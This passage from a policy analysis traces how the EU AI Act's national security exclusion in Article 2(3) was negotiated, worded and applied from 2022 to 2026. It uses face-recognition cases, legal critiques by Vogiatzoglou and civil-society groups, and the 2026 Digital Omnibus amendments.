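Germany's three governing parties had agreed to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through European law, as *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023) notes. AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* (2022) accused ministers of abandoning that promise in the general approach. The ban covered only live identification by or for law enforcement authorities, so private companies and other public bodies could keep using the technology, and anyone could search stored video. AlgorithmWatch complained that even this limited ban would not apply where member states "allude to" national security. The exclusion does require an actual national security purpose, but it does not assign any authority to check for one.

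Citing unnamed sources in government and parliament, AlgorithmWatch blamed the German interior ministry under Nancy Faeser for the demands for weaker limits on face recognition and more exemptions in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Germany had also called for a separate law on the use of AI by public authorities. AlgorithmWatch concluded that this plan no longer served to strengthen fundamental rights.

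Other evidence makes Germany's position look more divided. Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023) describes written comments from October 2022 in which Germany was much closer to the European Parliament than the Council was on biometric recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing. Germany repeated these points in November but still supported the general approach. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), it noted "some need for improvements" and asked negotiators to consider them in the talks with Parliament. Neither the statement nor Euractiv's list of German concerns mentions the national security exclusion.

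## The negotiations with Parliament, the 2024 text and its application

France had expected the European Parliament to threaten the exclusion, and Parliament and the Council did start far apart. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's draft by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it amended paragraphs 1, 2 and 4 of Article 2 and added five new paragraphs, but left paragraph 3 unchanged. Parliament therefore entered the trilogue with the Commission's 2021 wording, which excluded only military AI. It also kept Recital 12, including the link to the EU's foreign and security policy, and changed only "user" to "deployer", the Act's new term for whoever operates a system.

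Parliament's acceptance of the Commission's wording is weaker evidence of its intent than an amendment would have been. Members who opposed a national security exclusion could accept that wording, but so could members who thought, as the Commission apparently did, that national security was outside the Act anyway. Other amendments suggest that Parliament wanted fewer exceptions for security work. In the recitals, it deleted "public security" from the reasons for which a government could let a company sell a high-risk system before its conformity assessment. It also wanted to ban live remote biometric identification in public places for every purpose. Read with the military-only exclusion, that ban would have covered civilian intelligence services. In the face-recognition example, it would have stopped the police, the intelligence service and its contractor from running the software in the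 public square.

### The compromises of October 2023

The trilogue opened on the day of Parliament's vote. Spain, which held the Presidency in the second half of 2023, tried and failed to settle the Act's scope at the third meeting, on 2 and 3 October. The Council put national security into a package with the bans and the exceptions for police in a note to the ambassadors dated 17 October. Parliament would give up some of the bans it had added. In return, the governments would accept tighter conditions on live face recognition, such as a list of 16 serious crimes instead of the Commission's 32.

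The note suggested two compromises on national security. One was to replace the exclusion with a statement that the Act was "without prejudice to the competences and responsibility of the Member States" in defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The other was to keep the Council's exclusion for defence but find more flexible wording for national security, perhaps from the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products. The recitals could also refer to the relevant case law.

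The statement on competences would have been a large concession by the Council. It protects what a government does to keep the country safe, and it does not mention AI systems or the companies that sell them. If the article had included "in line with EU law" and a recital had cited the case law, a firm selling face-recognition software to an intelligence service would have been unlikely to get an exemption after the 2020 judgments. The result would have been close to what ten civil-society organisations had asked of the Council a year earlier.

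### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December 2023

Much of what is known about the governments' positions comes from Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and interviewed people present at the negotiations. They published their findings shortly before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. In November 2022, France demanded that the exclusion be kept "at all costs". Eight governments backed the French position at a later meeting: Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. Czechia and Sweden had wanted a broad clause since 2021, but Finland had asked only for clarity that year.

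Together with France, these countries have a little over 40% of the EU's population. The Council could adopt the Act only if the governments in favour represented at least 65%, so the nine could have blocked it by voting together. Investigate Europe does not report that any of them threatened to do so, but Parliament's negotiators had reason to take the possibility seriously.

The last round of talks began on 6 December. Spain wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. An official who took part told Investigate Europe that the negotiators spent a day and a half in one room. They did not get to the bans until six in the morning. A source in Parliament said the fight over the exclusion "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

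Parliament lost on the main issue, since the final Act excludes national security and the private firms that work for it, but it did recover some wording. The negotiators restored the adverb "exclusively", which Parliament had kept and the Czech Presidency had removed. They also added a sentence on the member states' competences, similar to the one in the October note.

### Article 2(3) in the final Act

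Parliament approved the agreed text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The table compares Article 2(3) of the Act with the Council's general approach. The Council's wording is from Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the institutions' drafts. The final wording is from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

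| Element | General approach, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of EU law | "activities which fall outside the scope of Union law" | "areas outside the scope of Union law" | Little or none |
| What "in any event" protects | "activities concerning military, defence or national security" | "the competences of the Member States concerning national security" | From activities to state powers |
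| Stages | "placed on the market, put into service, or used" | The same words | None |
| Altered systems | "with or without modification" | The same words | None |
| Purpose of the system | Activities "concerning" national security | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Narrower |
| Private firms | "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" | The same words | None |
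| Output from systems not supplied in the EU | Used for the excluded activities | Used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes | Narrower |

The sentence on competences is almost identical to one in the Data Act. It protects national security powers "regardless of the type of entity entrusted by the Member States" with the work, so it extends to a contractor with a government mandate. Unlike the October proposal, it omits the words "in line with EU law" and stands next to an exclusion of AI systems, which the October version was meant to replace. That exclusion depends only on a system's purpose, so a supplier without a government mandate can still rely on it.

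"Exclusively" could describe either the product or each sale and use. If it describes the product, the Act covers any system that also has a civilian use, so an intelligence service has to follow the Act whenever it uses ordinary commercial software. On the second reading, the service's own use can be exclusively for national security even though the product is not. The words "in so far" in the article support the second reading.

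Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, also appears to give the word "exclusively" little weight. Its opening sentence, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, omits the word and applies the exclusion to any "public or private entity". Its closing sentence, as reproduced by the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, says that a system a company has sold "for civilian or law enforcement purposes" "should not fall within the scope" of the Act if someone uses it for national security, with or without modification. The legislators took the recital largely from the general approach, where the article it explained did not contain "exclusively". A recital cannot override an article, so a court would have some room to give the word more force.

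### The effect on the five face-recognition cases

Under the interpretation in Recital 24, all five cases have the same outcome as under the December 2022 text. But for a company that sells one product for both police and intelligence work, that outcome now follows from the article, whereas in 2022 it depended on a recital.

The new wording matters more for operations with mixed purposes. Suppose the police and an intelligence service search a crowd together, using one watchlist of suspected terrorists and wanted burglars. Under the general approach, they could have described the search as an activity concerning national security. Under the final text, the search does not serve national security exclusively, so the Act's rules for police should apply. The operator of a nuclear power station also has a weaker claim to an exemption, because face recognition at its gates protects its own staff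 and property as well as the country.

Authorities also had more to gain by describing an operation as national security, because the final Act placed stricter conditions on police. Investigate Europe reports that the Act lets police use live face recognition only where "strictly necessary", and that investigators may use it for 16 listed crimes.

ECNL therefore saw little improvement. In April 2024, the Computer Weekly article *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* reported that ECNL still called the clause a "blanket exemption" and again warned about banned systems. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. That description fits intelligence services better than most companies, because most companies also sell to customers that the Act covers.

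### Vogiatzoglou's case against the exclusion

In December 2024, Vogiatzoglou argued that the clause conflicts with the Court's case law because it treats private firms and government bodies alike. She counts the case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act, so a future judgment could bring the Act back into line with the case law. She also cites the Court's long-standing rule of interpreting security exceptions to EU law strictly.

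The conflict is less certain than the need for a strict interpretation, because the 2006 ruling on passenger data leaves legislators room to write a broader exclusion into a new law. The Court could accept Article 2(3) as valid and still interpret it strictly, by ruling that an operation was ordinary policing or that a system did not serve national security exclusively.

Vogiatzoglou also considers the clause hard to apply. Security services often lack the money and skills to build AI themselves, so they buy from companies that have other customers. She concludes that a developer serving both national security and public security will have to make at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This overstates the burden, since Recital 24 lets an intelligence service use a compliant product, so the developer can sell one version to everyone.

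But if one version is enough, her broader conclusion is more plausible. She suspects that the exclusion will serve "more as a power play" than as a rule that companies use, because a separate product that skips the Act's requirements may not be profitable. This argument does not apply to firms that sell only to armies and intelligence services, which have no other customers for whom they must comply. It also has little bearing on the intelligence services themselves, which can ignore the bans and the rules for deployers even when their software comes from a compliant supplier.

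### Other laws that still apply

Governments and some lawyers answer that a system outside the AI Act is still subject to other law. Vogiatzoglou applies this point to data protection. The AI Act leaves in force the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU's directive on data protection in policing. Both exclude national security, but she interprets these exclusions, in light of the 2020 judgments, as covering only purely governmental work. On her reading, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply when an intelligence service receives personal data that a private company or the police collected.

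On this view, data protection law would bind the private contractor in the face-recognition example. It would probably also apply if the service filled its watchlist with photographs from an internet company, but it might not if the service used its own cameras, photographs and staff. Data protection law also does not replace the AI Act's requirements for suppliers, because it regulates the handling of personal data and does not require a software company to test its product's accuracy before selling it.

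The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state and has no general exclusion for national security. The Council of Europe's new convention on AI does exclude national security, as Korff had feared in his opinion for ECNL, but Vogiatzoglou points out that the new convention refers to governments' existing duties to protect human rights. Its explanatory report lists the European Convention and the United Nations' covenant on civil and political rights among the sources of those duties.

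National constitutions are a further limit. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that it was wrong to treat everything the Act exempts as permitted, and he expected the exemptions to have little effect in practice. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Constitutional review does not always stop surveillance. In May 2023, France's constitutional court approved AI-powered video surveillance for the Paris Olympics, although that measure did not depend on the exclusion in the AI Act.

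### Guidelines and proposals in 2025

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published guidelines on them, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines use the Court's 2020 definition of national security. Under them, the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who operates it, so an intelligence service that also has police duties must respect the bans when it does police work, while a private contractor is exempt when it works on national security.

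The guidelines cannot supply national safeguards for the work that the Act leaves out. In November 2025, Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian organisation affiliated with EDRi, asked its government to create such safeguards. Slovenia had written the Council's first national security exclusion four years earlier. The organisation warned in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) that authorities could cite national security to put protests under AI surveillance and avoid the Act's rules for police. Under the Court's definition, most protests concern public security at most, so such a claim should fail if it ever reached a judge.

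The organisation proposed a strict protocol to define the use of AI for national security narrowly and separate it from criminal investigation. It also wanted a public register of all AI systems in the public sector, including those for national security, and an internal procedure for immediately suspending any system that violated fundamental rights. It asked for tighter national rules on the use of face recognition by police and migration authorities, including a clear authorisation procedure for searches of recorded video.

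These proposals are consistent with the governments' own argument, because a state with sole responsibility for national security can also write its own safeguards. The protocol would help clarify the boundary that the Act leaves undefined. The public register could expose an intelligence service's capabilities, but a confidential one that a parliamentary committee or a court could inspect would avoid much of that problem. Danes je nov dan also argued that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion and that states must respect proportionality in any case. The second point is correct under the European Convention, but EU principles such as proportionality bind a state only where EU law applies.

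### The 2026 amendments

The EU has since amended the Act without reopening the question of national security. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to simplify the Act. By 17 April 2026, according to a Council note, five topics remained for the next trilogue, and national security was not one of them. The five were new bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, the treatment of AI in products such as machinery, the powers of the Commission's AI Office, the deadline for marking AI-generated content, and the deadline for setting up national test environments.

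Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026. They took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Osborne Clarke's copy shows changes to Article 2(2) and 2(7) and a new Article 2(13), but Article 2(3) is the same as in 2024. Article 2(3) applies to both the new bans and the old ones.

The amendments did delay much of the exclusion's practical effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main duties for high-risk systems such as remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that sells face-recognition software to the police does not have to meet the Act's testing and documentation requirements either, so a supplier to an intelligence service gains little from its exemption. The distinction between police work and national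 security already matters for the Act's bans, which are in force.
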